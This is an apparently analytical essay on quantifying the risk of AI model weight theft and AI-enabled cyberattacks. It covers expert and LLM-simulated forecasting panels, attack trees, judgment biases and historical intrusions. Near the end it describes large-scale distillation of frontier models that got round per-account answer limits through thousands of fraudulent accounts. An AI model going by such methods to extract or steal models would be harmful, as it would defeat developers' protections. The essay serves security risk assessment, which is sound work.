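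A companion paper by Murray and colleagues sets out the method. The analyst picks an attacker, a target and a type of attack, then splits this scenario into factors: the number of such attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage from a success. Starting values for each factor, in a world without useful AI, come from threat reports and case histories. The analyst then chooses a benchmark, a standard test of what an AI model can do, and asks experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given score. A computer draws values at random from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and multiplies them to get a range for the yearly damage.

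The aim is to support claims such as "if an AI model scores above some level, we can be 90 percent confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion." Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise follows, someone can look for the error. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

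The ransomware scenario used two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. Experts saw five tasks from a benchmark, ordered by difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI model that could solve it and all the easier ones but nothing harder, and estimated the factor for a gang with access to that model. Ten factors and five tasks made 50 estimates.

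Each estimate required four numbers under the IDEA protocol and a written reason, so one round required 200 numbers and 50 explanations from each expert. After the first round, superforecasters led an online discussion, and the experts then privately answered again. To reduce the work, the researchers had left out any step that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time without AI. They approached 43 experts, and nine accepted.

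The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while these quantities have no upper limit.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges where their best guess was further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. They treat a high correlation as a sign of good judgment, which assumes that everyone has the same information. That assumption fails for secret attacks, where the one expert who has seen a case should be both far from the average and very sure.

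One expert gave a figure a third of the starting value, apparently without taking that value into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks linked to a factor, which is the right answer for someone who thinks the benchmark has nothing to do with the factor. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the team acknowledges that some experts found their benchmark task "not really relevant" to the attack step they were estimating. The team considers the reliance on only two benchmarks probably the main limitation of the method.

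Analysts rating weight theft would have an easier job in that they don't need a benchmark. They would still need experts to accept the premise of each question, which they could check by leaving a blank space for objections.

### Panels made of language models

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the human panel with a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it five personas, short descriptions of imaginary security experts, and collected one set of estimates from each. On the ransomware scenario, which both panels rated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower, and the two panels' estimates of how much AI would increase total damage sometimes differed more than tenfold.

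The method did worst where human experts are hardest to find. In the OC5 espionage scenario, the AI of 2025 would reduce the expected damage from a top state's operations, according to the simulated experts' estimates. They wrote that AI tools could hinder an attacker, but they had also replaced wide, lopsided starting ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones, which lowers the average even if the attack hasn't changed.

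*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), which shares an author with the ransomware study, tested simulated panels more systematically. Each panel has five personas, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, all played by the same language model. Each persona answers separately and gives reasons, the model summarises the answers without attributing them, and each persona then revises its answer. Because the true feasibility of an attack is unknown, Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any good estimator should pass.

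In one test using published benchmark results, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's score, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the hidden one. The table gives results for panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The last column appears to average the two.

| Benchmark | Agents | Panel's average error | Error from guessing the average of the other scores | Correlation with true scores, names hidden → shown |
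|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 10 | 5.7–6.1 points | 12.3 points | 0.30 → 0.71 |
| Cybench | 20 | 4.5–4.9 points | 20.0 points | −0.22 → 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 23 | 4.9–5.6 points | 16.7 points | −0.40 → 0.92 |

The BountyBench correlations compare agents within one type of task. Across all its task types, the two models reached 0.95 and 0.97.

These are good predictions, but most of the improvement came from telling the panel which AI models the agents used. The negative correlations arise because a panel that sees only the other scores will guess something near their average, and that average is slightly lower whenever the hidden score is high. Knowing the names let the panel draw on what it had read about how strong each model is. No comparable ranking exists for intelligence services that try to steal from AI companies.

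The benchmark test also used only one round, so it measures the accuracy of the average of five answers and can't show whether the Delphi rounds helped. The personas' own ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three earlier studies by human experts. In one of these, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two groups of experts estimated an attacker's chance of developing malicious software with AI help, given a 25 percent chance without it. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human group by 5.0 percentage points on average, and the Claude Opus 4.1 panel by 12.8. The two human groups differed from each other by 16.6 points. A band on RAND's scale is only 20 points wide, so two well-qualified panels could easily put the same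 attack in different bands.

In the December 2025 ransomware study, the simulated panels again matched the human medians well on probabilities and less well on counts. They also gave much lower figures for the ransom paid. The briefing gave the share of victims who pay, 30 percent, and the amount each paying victim hands over, $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount per paying victim. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, the gap with the human experts mostly closed.

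An advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst could test every question on a language model and find the ambiguous ones before taking up any specialist's time. However, Lorenz and Fritz looked for the misunderstanding because the simulated answers disagreed with the human ones. They would not have noticed a misunderstanding that happened to produce agreement.

The third study was about how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the medians of both simulated panels were about half the human median, even though the subject has a large scientific literature.

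Giving a model different personas adds little variety to its answers. In the first round, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points per ransomware question, while one persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the difference between personas fell to 0.5, but the difference between models barely changed, at 4.4. Five personas are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to five experts, so their final agreement is almost useless as a sign of certainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the differences between models instead.

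Agreement between simulated and human panels is also weak evidence that either is right. The models learned from the same incident reports, news stories and research papers that the human experts read. If a security firm's widely quoted report exaggerates how often gangs succeed, both panels' estimates will probably be too high, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Lorenz and Fritz used two human studies that came out after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised the answers, but they could have been trained on the same sources the experts read.

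The problem is worse for weight theft. RAND published its 190 ratings in 2024, so a recent language model was probably trained on them, or on articles about them. A simulated panel that gave bribery by a criminal gang a 4 might only be repeating RAND's rating. The public record also leaves out most of what states do, which is why people with secret knowledge are consulted, and a model trained on that record has the same gap.

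RAND is well placed to run a better test, because it never published the scores from its 2026 study of algorithmic secrets. It could give the same worksheets to a simulated panel and compare the answers for each class of attacker. If the model matches the experts for amateurs and gangs but not for the most capable states, RAND would know where language models can replace people. A match for every class would suggest that the experts added little to the public record.

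### 272 experts and a strict rule for consensus

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger Delphi in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks, one of which combined weapons and cyberattacks. Of these, 214 (79 percent) finished all three rounds. Experts rated most aspects of a risk only if they considered themselves knowledgeable about it, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

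Saeri and colleagues defined consensus for their questions about who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, whereas RAND used the word without defining it. At least 90 percent of the answers on a five-point scale had to be within one point of the median, and more than 60 percent had to be exactly on it. Experts reached consensus far more often at the ends of the scale than in the middle. They did so for 81 percent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

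The rule would be awkward for RAND's matrix. If seven of ten experts rated an attack 2 and three rated it 1, the rule would count this as consensus, although those three think the company needs no defence against that class of attacker. The rule is also harsh on small groups, because with nine raters or fewer, a single expert two points from the median prevents consensus. Most of RAND's rows probably had about that many raters. A useful rule for weight theft would be based on the share of experts on each side of the 20 percent boundary.

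Saeri and colleagues deliberately used no consensus rule for how severe each risk is. Each expert distributed 100 points over five levels, from negligible to catastrophic harm, and the study reports the averages. On average, the panel gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations take no extra precautions, with a 95 percent interval of 15.1 to 27.5 percent. That interval measures uncertainty about the average, not disagreement among the experts. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

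A large panel can't correct a bias that its members share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risks, and then choose which risks to rate, may be more worried than other experts.

In later rounds, they also filled in each expert's earlier answers to save the experts time. This makes it easy to leave everything unchanged, so stable answers may reflect conviction or just a wish to finish. RAND's experts faced a similar temptation when they received a table that already contained scores.

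### What a full Delphi on weight theft would cost

RAND's matrix has 38 attacks and five classes of attacker, so a full Delphi would ask each expert for 190 ratings a round, almost four times the load in the ransomware study. The next table shows what two rounds with 32 experts, the size of RAND's 2024 panel, would take, assuming five minutes to give each rating and its reason, and $300 an hour for an expert's time. Lorenz and Fritz put the usual fee at several hundred dollars.

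| What each expert rates | Ratings per round | Hours per expert, two rounds | Total cost of experts' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 attacks | 190 | 32 | $304,000 |
| The 66 cells around RAND's 20 percent boundary | 66 | 11 | $106,000 |
| Ten attacks that the expert knows well | 50 | 8 | $80,000 |
| The seven attacks that RAND marked as changing fast | 35 | 6 | $56,000 |

Even the most expensive version costs less than half a percent of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. It is harder to find people who will spend four working days on questionnaires, particularly if they run a company's security or work for an intelligence agency. People who know only about software would also often be guessing when asked about wiretaps and armed break-ins.

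The ten-attack version looks the most practical. Each participant would give 50 ratings a round, as many as the nine ransomware experts managed, and each attack would have about eight raters. This requires 31 people to finish, so about 40 have to start if 79 percent of them finish, as in the study by Saeri and colleagues. Only about one in five of the people invited to either study took part, so an analyst would need to send about 200 invitations. There may not be 200 people who know enough about stealing secrets from AI companies, and losing one of them can matter a lot. If the only wiretap specialist drops out after the first round, the later median for wiretaps will come entirely from people who don't specialize in them.

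A three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months, according to a source that Lorenz and Fritz cite, and publication takes longer. Saeri and colleagues published about seven months after their last round, and RAND's 2026 study appeared fourteen months after its workshop. Some ratings could be out of date by then. An analyst could run the larger study once and repeat only the seven fast-changing attacks each year, with each repeat taking about six hours per expert.

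## Rating an attack step by step or as a whole

Each of a panel's ratings covers a single attack vector, which only has to bring the attacker closer to the model weights, but a company usually wants to know the chance of a complete theft. An analyst can ask experts for that chance directly, or ask them about each step and calculate it from their answers.

### Attack trees

The usual tool for the calculation is an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method with the example of a safe. The thief's goal of opening the safe goes at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. The thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination, and any one of these is enough. But learning the combination by eavesdropping works only if the thief listens in and the owner says the numbers aloud.

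If the chances of the individual steps are p₁, p₂ and so on, and the steps are independent, the chance of reaching the goal is

- p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ when every step must succeed
- 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) when one of several alternatives is enough.

A tree can also include the cost of each step. The costs of required steps are added together, and where there are alternatives, only the cheapest counts. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay so that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes threats, at $60,000. RAND's matrix would show a lower rating for bribery after the pay rise, but not that the thief could switch to threats.

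Trees also let specialists work separately. A computer expert doesn't need to know how to crack a safe, only the figure at the top of the safe's tree. Schneier thought this would suit a national security agency that keeps its attack expertise in separate compartments. Similarly, cleared experts could give a panel one figure for wiretaps without explaining the branches underneath.

### Three steps at 70 percent

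Suppose a gang has to get into a developer's network, reach the system that holds the weights, and copy them out before anyone stops it. Experts give each step a 70 percent chance. The numbers are invented, but the total depends heavily on how the steps are related:

| Assumption | Chance of theft | Band on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| The three steps are independent | 34% | 2 |
| The same, plus a separate route with a 30% chance | 54% | 3 |
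| One insider makes all three steps succeed or fail together | 70% | 4 |
| The same, plus the separate route | 79% | 4 |

In the insider case, the 70 percent is the chance that the gang has recruited the right person. All three steps succeed or fail together depending on whether it has, so multiplying their probabilities would count the same uncertainty three times.

Succeeding at one step can also make another harder, for example if breaking into the network alerts the people who guard the weights. In the extreme case, three steps with a 70 percent chance of success each fail in a different 30 percent of attempts, so only 10 percent of attempts succeed. Three steps at 70 percent are therefore compatible with any chance of theft from 10 to 70 percent.

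An analyst can avoid the problem by asking about each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have worked. For example, one question might be how likely the gang is to reach the weights if it is already in the network. Answers of 70, 90 and 90 percent to the three questions imply a 57 percent chance of theft, and multiplying them is valid however the steps are related. According to the survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), many methods descend from these trees, while another family uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that give each event's probability conditional on the events it depends on. The Bayesian methods can therefore represent the insider directly.

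RAND's matrix doesn't contain these conditional chances, so multiplying its ratings doesn't give the chance of theft. Even if the steps were independent, the width of the bands would make the result very vague. Three steps rated 4 would give anything from 22 to 51 percent, and three rated 5 would give 51 percent or more. Each rating also assumes that the operation can use its people, time and money on that vector, but in a real theft the attackers have to divide them among several.

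Willingness is also a problem because RAND included it in every rating. Suppose a government is 50 percent likely to be willing to steal the weights, and certain to succeed at all three steps if it tries. Each step is then rated 50 percent and the product is about 13 percent, although the true chance is 50 percent.

### Branches that nobody misses

All of this assumes the tree is complete. Schneier admits there is always a chance of forgetting an attack, and recommends giving the tree to someone else to add to, over several months if necessary.

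*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of a 1978 study, suggests that reviewers aren't good at noticing gaps. The study used a fault tree, the engineering relative of the attack tree, which lists the things that could go wrong with a system. Experienced mechanics saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". They estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics saw the tree with three branches removed. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen enough to cover the missing branches, but it rose only about half that much.

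Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why a shortened fault tree biases people's judgments. People might not think of the missing causes, they might be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they might trust the list because it seems to come from a credible source. Failing to think of the missing causes was the main reason, and confusion about the branches added to the bias. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the field were less biased by a shortened tree, but they still didn't adjust fully.

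These findings suggest that when a panel receives a ready-made list of attacks, asking the experts whether anything is missing is unlikely to be enough. Having them write down their own routes before they see the list should work better, since the difficulty is mostly in thinking of the missing ones. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a textbook for CIA analysts, likewise recommends that a group of people with different backgrounds list every possibility, however remote, before anyone judges how likely each one is, because people are "rather poor at thinking of all the possibilities". RAND did something similar in 2024 by making its first interviews open-ended.

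The estimated chance of theft will be too low if it omits an alternative way to carry out the attack, and too high if it omits a requirement. If the gang in the example also needs to learn the model's architecture, and has an even chance of doing so, its chance of success falls from 34 percent to 17 percent.

### More detail, higher numbers

How the analyst divides the tree into branches also affects the answers. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail to the whole tree, or to some of its branches, made little difference. But when they presented one branch as two separate ones, people thought it was more important.

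Tversky and Koehler (1994) give a general account of such effects in *Support Theory*, arguing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" is the same event as "death from an accident", but it tends to get a higher probability. Spelling out the alternatives to an event also lowers its judged probability.

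An analyst could therefore use a list of true statements to raise a panel's estimate of theft, by listing ways to succeed, or to lower it, by listing ways to fail, such as an employee reporting a bribe or an alarm going off during the transfer. It is safest to show the panel both lists, or to give each list to a random half and compare the answers. Tversky and Koehler also found that the estimates for the parts added up to less of an excess over the estimate for the whole when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities. This is a reason to ask how many of 100 imaginary gangs would succeed, as the IDEA protocol does.

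The layout of RAND's list could have a similar effect. Some categories gained rows between 2024 and 2026 and others lost them, and a category with more rows may look more important to readers even if the threat is unchanged.

Each additional step that a theft requires makes it less likely, or at best leaves its probability the same, but a detailed story is easier to imagine. In the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, Heuer writes that constructing a detailed scenario raises an event's perceived probability, and that CIA analysts have had this experience with their own analytical tools. An expert who has just read a detailed account of a ten-step theft may well rate it as more likely than "somebody steals the weights", even though the second description covers every possible theft, including the first.

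### What people get wrong about the whole

Judging a whole attack directly produces its own consistent errors. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 percent red, which has a 48 percent chance, to a simple bet with a 50 percent chance. They also preferred the simple bet to betting on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red, which has a 52 percent chance.

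The two errors bias estimates of weight theft in opposite directions. An expert who considers a single long operation will probably overestimate its chance of success, because each step's chance stands out more than the number of steps. An expert who considers dozens of unlikely routes to the weights will probably underestimate the chance that at least one works.

*Modelling Cyber-Security Experts' Decision Making Processes using Aggregation Operators* examines how 39 experts at GCHQ combined the difficulty of individual steps into a judgment of a whole attack. Working in silence at separate desks, the experts rated 26 components and ranked ten complete attacks on an imaginary government system by how hard they would be to carry out unnoticed. The researchers then searched for the rule that best turned each expert's component ratings into that expert's ranking. The best rules always put at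 least 92 percent of the weight on the hardest component, and the rankings they produced had an average correlation of about 0.62 with the experts' own. Rules fitted to half of the experts had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 when applied to the other half.

So the experts mostly judged a chain by its hardest link and paid little attention to its length. A chain can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely step. Judged by that step alone, a chain of three steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, would be rated at about 70 percent. That is correct if the steps always succeed or fail together, but about twice the true figure if they are independent. The study can't show whether the experts made this error, or how large it was, because their ratings aren't probabilities and nobody carried out the ten attacks. The correlation measures whether the experts were consistent with themselves.

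The same experts rated factors that affect how difficult each component is for an attacker, such as whether public tools exist. A weighted average of these factors had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' overall ratings for components that an attacker has to break into, but only 0.23 for components that an attacker only has to get around. The analyst had asked seven questions about the first kind and three about the second, and those three evidently missed most of what the experts considered in their overall ratings.

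Ellerby, McCulloch and colleagues, in *Exploring how Component Factors and their Uncertainty Affect Judgements of Risk*, analysed ratings from 38 experts at GCHQ's information security arm. The questions are the same, so this is probably the same survey and not a second confirmation. Experts who gave wider ranges for how inherently difficult an attack was, or how easily it would go unnoticed, also gave wider ranges for its overall difficulty, even after allowing for some people drawing wider ranges than others. Ranges for the steps therefore seem to be informative about where the doubt lies, which is more encouraging than the Swedish exercise, where the experts' stated confidence hardly varied.

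*Expert knowledge elicitation for skill level categorization of attack paths* (Mézešová and Bahsi, 2019) drew on experts to sort whole paths by the skill they require, a form of rating closer to RAND's attacker classes. Rating a path by its hardest step makes sense for skill, since an amateur who can manage four steps out of five still can't complete the path. It works less well for probability, because every uncertain step lowers the chance of success.

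### Letting a program do the multiplication

*A Manual for the Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues, 2014) describes a program, built by the Stockholm group at KTH, that calculates the chance of a whole attack from its steps. The user draws the organisation's network and staff, and the program supplies 59 kinds of attack step, 58 kinds of defence and the probabilities connecting them. It then simulates the network many times. In each run it chooses at random which uncertain defences are in place and which steps work, and the chance of an attack is the share of runs in which it succeeds. If one defence protects two steps, it is present for both or absent for both, so the simulation captures that dependence without a special formula.

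The calculation also depends on time. In the manual's formula for deceiving an employee, an attacker with five units of time has about a 30 percent chance of success if staff have had awareness training and 70 percent if they haven't.

The manual includes a list of corrections. In one version, switching on a stricter password check raised an attacker's chance of guessing a password from 60 to 100 percent, when it should have fallen to zero. The developers called this an "absurd result" and traced it to an error in a single step. They could see that it was absurd only because they had an expectation about the attack as a whole. An earlier version assumed that certain defences were in place unless the user entered something else, and the developers changed this default to 50 percent. A mistaken default like that is much harder to spot, because the results look reasonable.

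*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* describes how a student tested the program's successor on a model of an industrial control system. The student used the same method that the group had used for the original, a Turing test, in which a judge compares answers from people and from a machine without knowing which is which. Four of the five security experts interviewed devised attack paths for a given scenario. A program that passes such a test gives answers that look like an expert's, which is useful if experts are scarce, but it may share experts' mistakes.

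### Seven percent or "medium"

Bryant (2025), in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees*, argues that US weapons programmes should use attack trees with probabilities instead of scores from 1 to 5. In Bryant's example of an imaginary drone, an expert might give attackers a 7 percent chance of getting into the ground station. Colleagues can dispute that estimate and testers can check it against results, which is hard to do with a rating of "medium". An expert who isn't sure about the 7 percent can enter a range instead, such as 1 to 15 percent.

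When experts have to supply the probabilities, Bryant prefers to ask them about combinations of a few factors and fit an equation to the answers. One such model took 45 questions, and a version with more factors would have taken 720. According to Bryant, studies show that equations like this are more accurate than the direct judgments of the experts they came from. That is plausible, since an equation gives the same answer to the same question every time and people don't. The equation would still reproduce an error that all the experts share.

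Bryant's calculation for insiders shows how a precise tree can go wrong. A study of the US defence workforce found 83 confirmed cases of insiders taking information between 1985 and 2017. In a workforce of two to three million, that is about one person in a million per year. Bryant multiplies this rate by ten to allow for insiders who were never caught. On that estimate, if 50 people can access the drone's encryption key, the chance that one of them hands it over is 0.05 percent.

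RAND's experts gave a top state more than an 80 percent chance of bribing its way closer to the weights at an average technology company, which is at least 1,600 times Bryant's figure of 0.05 percent. Much of the gap arises because Bryant's figure is for how often an ordinary employee turns out to be a spy, while RAND's is for what happens when a top state makes recruiting one a priority. RAND's question is the relevant one for a leading AI developer, and an attack tree with 0.05 percent in that branch would make the company feel far too safe. Bryant says that the method still needs testing on real, complex systems.

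### Using one estimate to check the other

Small errors in rating each step compound in long attack trees. If an attack has ten required steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success, the whole attack has about a 60 percent chance. If experts rate each step at 90 percent, the result falls to about 35 percent. Errors in different directions partly cancel out, but consistently guessing slightly low makes the result less accurate with each added step. Estimates of the whole attack avoid this problem but don't show which steps the expert considered.

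Asking for both is cheap, because the chance of a complete theft needs only five more questions, one for each class of attacker. To limit anchoring, half of the panel could answer these before rating any steps and the other half afterwards. When an expert's two figures are far apart, the direction of the gap suggests what to ask next:

| The whole estimate is | Possible fault in the tree | Possible fault in the whole estimate |
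|---|---|---|
| Much higher than the calculated one | It lacks a route, or treats linked steps as independent | The expert judged by the hardest step or was thinking of a vivid case |
| Much lower than the calculated one | It lacks a required step, or one step alerts the defenders to the next | The expert overlooked how many routes there are |

Suppose an expert puts the gang's chance of theft at 60 percent but rates each of the three steps at 70 percent, which gives a product of 34 percent. The analyst asks what makes the whole so likely, and the expert explains that any gang that gets in probably has an insider. The analyst then asks for the step ratings again with that in mind, and the expert gives 70 percent for the first step, 95 for the second if the first has worked, and 90 for the third. The product is now 60 percent, and the company has learned that its main problem is insider recruitment.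 If the expert can't explain the gap, the analyst should report both figures.

Whether the step-by-step or whole-attack figure deserves more trust depends on what the experts have seen. Investigators who have followed hundreds of ransomware attacks from start to finish can probably judge a new one directly, and a tree may only add errors. Hardly anyone has seen a state steal a frontier model's weights, but many people have seen one of the steps, so for OC4 and OC5 it is better to start with the conditional steps. The few experts who know of a comparable operation can then help most by checking the finished tree for missing branches.

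## Known intrusions as evidence and as anchors

When experts judge a kind of theft that nobody has seen, they usually reason from break-ins they know about. A famous break-in is stronger evidence than any opinion because it proves that some attacker once succeeded. But it also comes to mind more easily than an ordinary one, so it can distort ratings of attacks that have little in common with it.

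### Four famous cases

Four of the best-known cases that RAND cites in its 2024 study are these:

| Case | What it proves | Cost and time | How a theft of weights would differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, software that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010 | A top state will combine secret software flaws, suppliers and a person on site to reach one isolated target | At least four zero-days, several front companies and attacks on five suppliers | The attackers wanted to break machines, so they had no terabytes to carry out |
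| Operation Aurora, the 2009–10 intrusion at Google and other US companies | Deceptive messages to chosen employees can lead to a leading technology company's trade secrets | RAND gives neither | Source code is far smaller than a model's weights |
| The 2017 leaks of NSA and CIA hacking tools | Agencies keep stocks of zero-days and sometimes lose them | The NSA reportedly knew of one flaw for years before the public did | A list of tools doesn't show how often they worked |
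| Lapsus$, a loose group that broke into Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and others | A group that includes teenagers can get into some of the richest technology companies | Apparently little money | Microsoft described the group's access as "limited", and what it took was source code |

The zero-days may have been a relatively inexpensive part of Stuxnet. At the market prices RAND cites, four of them would cost between $40,000 and $10 million, at most 1 percent of the $1 billion that an OC5 operation can spend. A gang would find it much harder to set up similar front companies or recruit someone like the mechanic who reportedly got into the plant.

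The attackers who broke into Google, whom most analysts link to China, started with a kind of attack to which RAND gives a feasibility score of 3 even for amateurs. An expert who pictures every state operation as another Stuxnet will underrate such simple methods.

An ability can move from one attacker class to another when a tool leaks. After the NSA tool EternalBlue leaked, other attackers used the same flaw in the WannaCry outbreak, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. A rating for OC3 can therefore rise suddenly without any gang becoming more skilled.

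The four cases don't show how often such attacks succeed. If a leading cyber power used all 100 of its OC4 operations in a year for the same kind of attack, and each had a 5 percent chance of success (a 1 on RAND's scale), the chance of at least one success would be about 99 percent. Over ten years, about 50 would succeed, which is easily enough to produce a famous case.

### Why the public record errs in both directions

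Most top-level state attacks stay secret, and failed attempts also tend to go unreported. The public record could therefore overstate or understate the chance of success, depending on whether successful or failed attacks are hidden more often.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts and 300 succeed, so the true success rate is 30 percent, a 2 on RAND's scale.

| Successes that become public | Failures that become public | Public cases | Apparent success rate | Rating it suggests |
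|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 15 successes, 7 failures | 68% | 4 |
| 5% | 5% | 15 successes, 35 failures | 30% | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 3 successes, 35 failures | 8% | 1 |

The first row probably resembles ransomware, because a company whose systems are locked can't easily hide the attack, while a company that blocks one has little reason to announce it. The last row is closer to espionage, where successful spies go unnoticed. The public count of successes is far too low in every row, but the apparent success rate can be too high or too low.

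The public may not learn of an operation for decades. RAND's examples include a weakness that someone built into the export version of a radio encryption standard used by police forces, which existed from 1995 and became public in 2023. RAND also cites a report on 17 families of malicious software that crossed into isolated networks over 15 years. All were suspected to be the work of states, and many ran for years before anyone detected them. The public record of what top states did in 2026 may not be reasonably complete until the 2040s.

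Leaks from inside an agency are less biased in this respect, because they can include failures. According to RAND, the documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA had mixed success in planting deliberate weaknesses in security products, an attack that RAND rates only 2 for OC5. RAND also cites a *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, a rare case in which the number of attempts is known, though their results are not.

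### Famous names look more numerous

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call availability bias. In a demonstration described in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article, people heard a list of well-known men and women and then judged whether it included more men or more women. They chose the sex with the more famous names, even though the list included more people of the other sex.

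Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of this bias on people who rate cyber attacks. Hagenaars's interviews come closest. They show that security professionals draw on large incidents they remember, but not how much this shifts their estimates.

Anchoring differs from availability bias because it needs a starting value. A case that comes with a number, such as "four zero-days", can cause both. An expert might rate the attack as highly feasible because the case is memorable, and also assume that any serious attacker needs about four zero-days.

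A few well-known cases can also supply much of the evidence for a table. Stuxnet, Lapsus$ and the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached many organisations through a software supplier, appear as examples for seven of RAND's 38 attack vectors. Those seven rows therefore have less separate evidence than they appear to, although RAND lists other examples for each.

Less famous cases might lead to different ratings. RAND's only example of an armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, the fourth break-in there in two years, in which the attackers overpowered a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. The robbers sound like ordinary criminals, yet RAND gives armed break-in a 1 for OC3. The rating may still be right, since thieves who want to resell hardware don't need to find a particular server or read what is on it. But an expert thinking of the Chicago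 robbery would probably rate criminals higher than one thinking of spies.

### Model distillation as a test

Events since 2024 allow a partial test of one rating, that for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Nevo and colleagues scored this attack 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 for OC1 to OC5, and marked it as one that could change very rapidly.

On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six China-based companies of industrial-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI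 development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

It makes little difference whether the companies belong to OC3 or OC4, because both have a score of 2, meaning a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. If only six companies had tried and all had succeeded, a 2 would look much too low, since that would happen only about four times in a thousand even at 40 percent each. If 15 had tried, the chance of six or more successes at 40 percent each would be about 60 percent. The agencies named the companies they caught, and nobody knows how many others tried and gave up.

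The verdict also depends on what counts as success. RAND describes distillation as replicating a model's functionality. In an April 2026 memo, the White House said the foreign copies lack the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If success means a copy as good as the original, a score of 2 or 3 may still be right. If it means a useful gain in a rival's model, the agencies' account suggests a 4 or 5, because they describe distillation as the core of how these companies develop models.

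One finding suggests that some rivals now come close to the originals. A November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China cites an American developer, which found that the newest open model from Zhipu (which the agencies call Z.AI) could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. It is unclear how much of this skill came from distillation, because Zhipu also does its own research and SecureWorld doesn't list Mythos Preview among Z.AI's targets.

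The advisory therefore doesn't refute the 2024 score, which covers a narrower question than the one AI companies now face. The warning that the attack could change rapidly was right, but it gave no direction or date, so it would have fitted almost any outcome. RAND could also have asked the experts to forecast a rating for two years later, which could then have been checked against events.

The defences RAND attached to the rating have held up less well. One of its SL3 measures limits the number of answers a user can get with one set of credentials. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese labs had generated 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the national security site Lawfare. That averages about 670 per account, which a busy customer could easily exceed. The think tank CNAS (2026) also says that distillation gets around the defences companies have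 built against weight theft.

### Attackers without a headcount

RAND defines its attacker classes partly by headcount. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept those definitions in 2026, although AI models had begun to do work that used to require a team.

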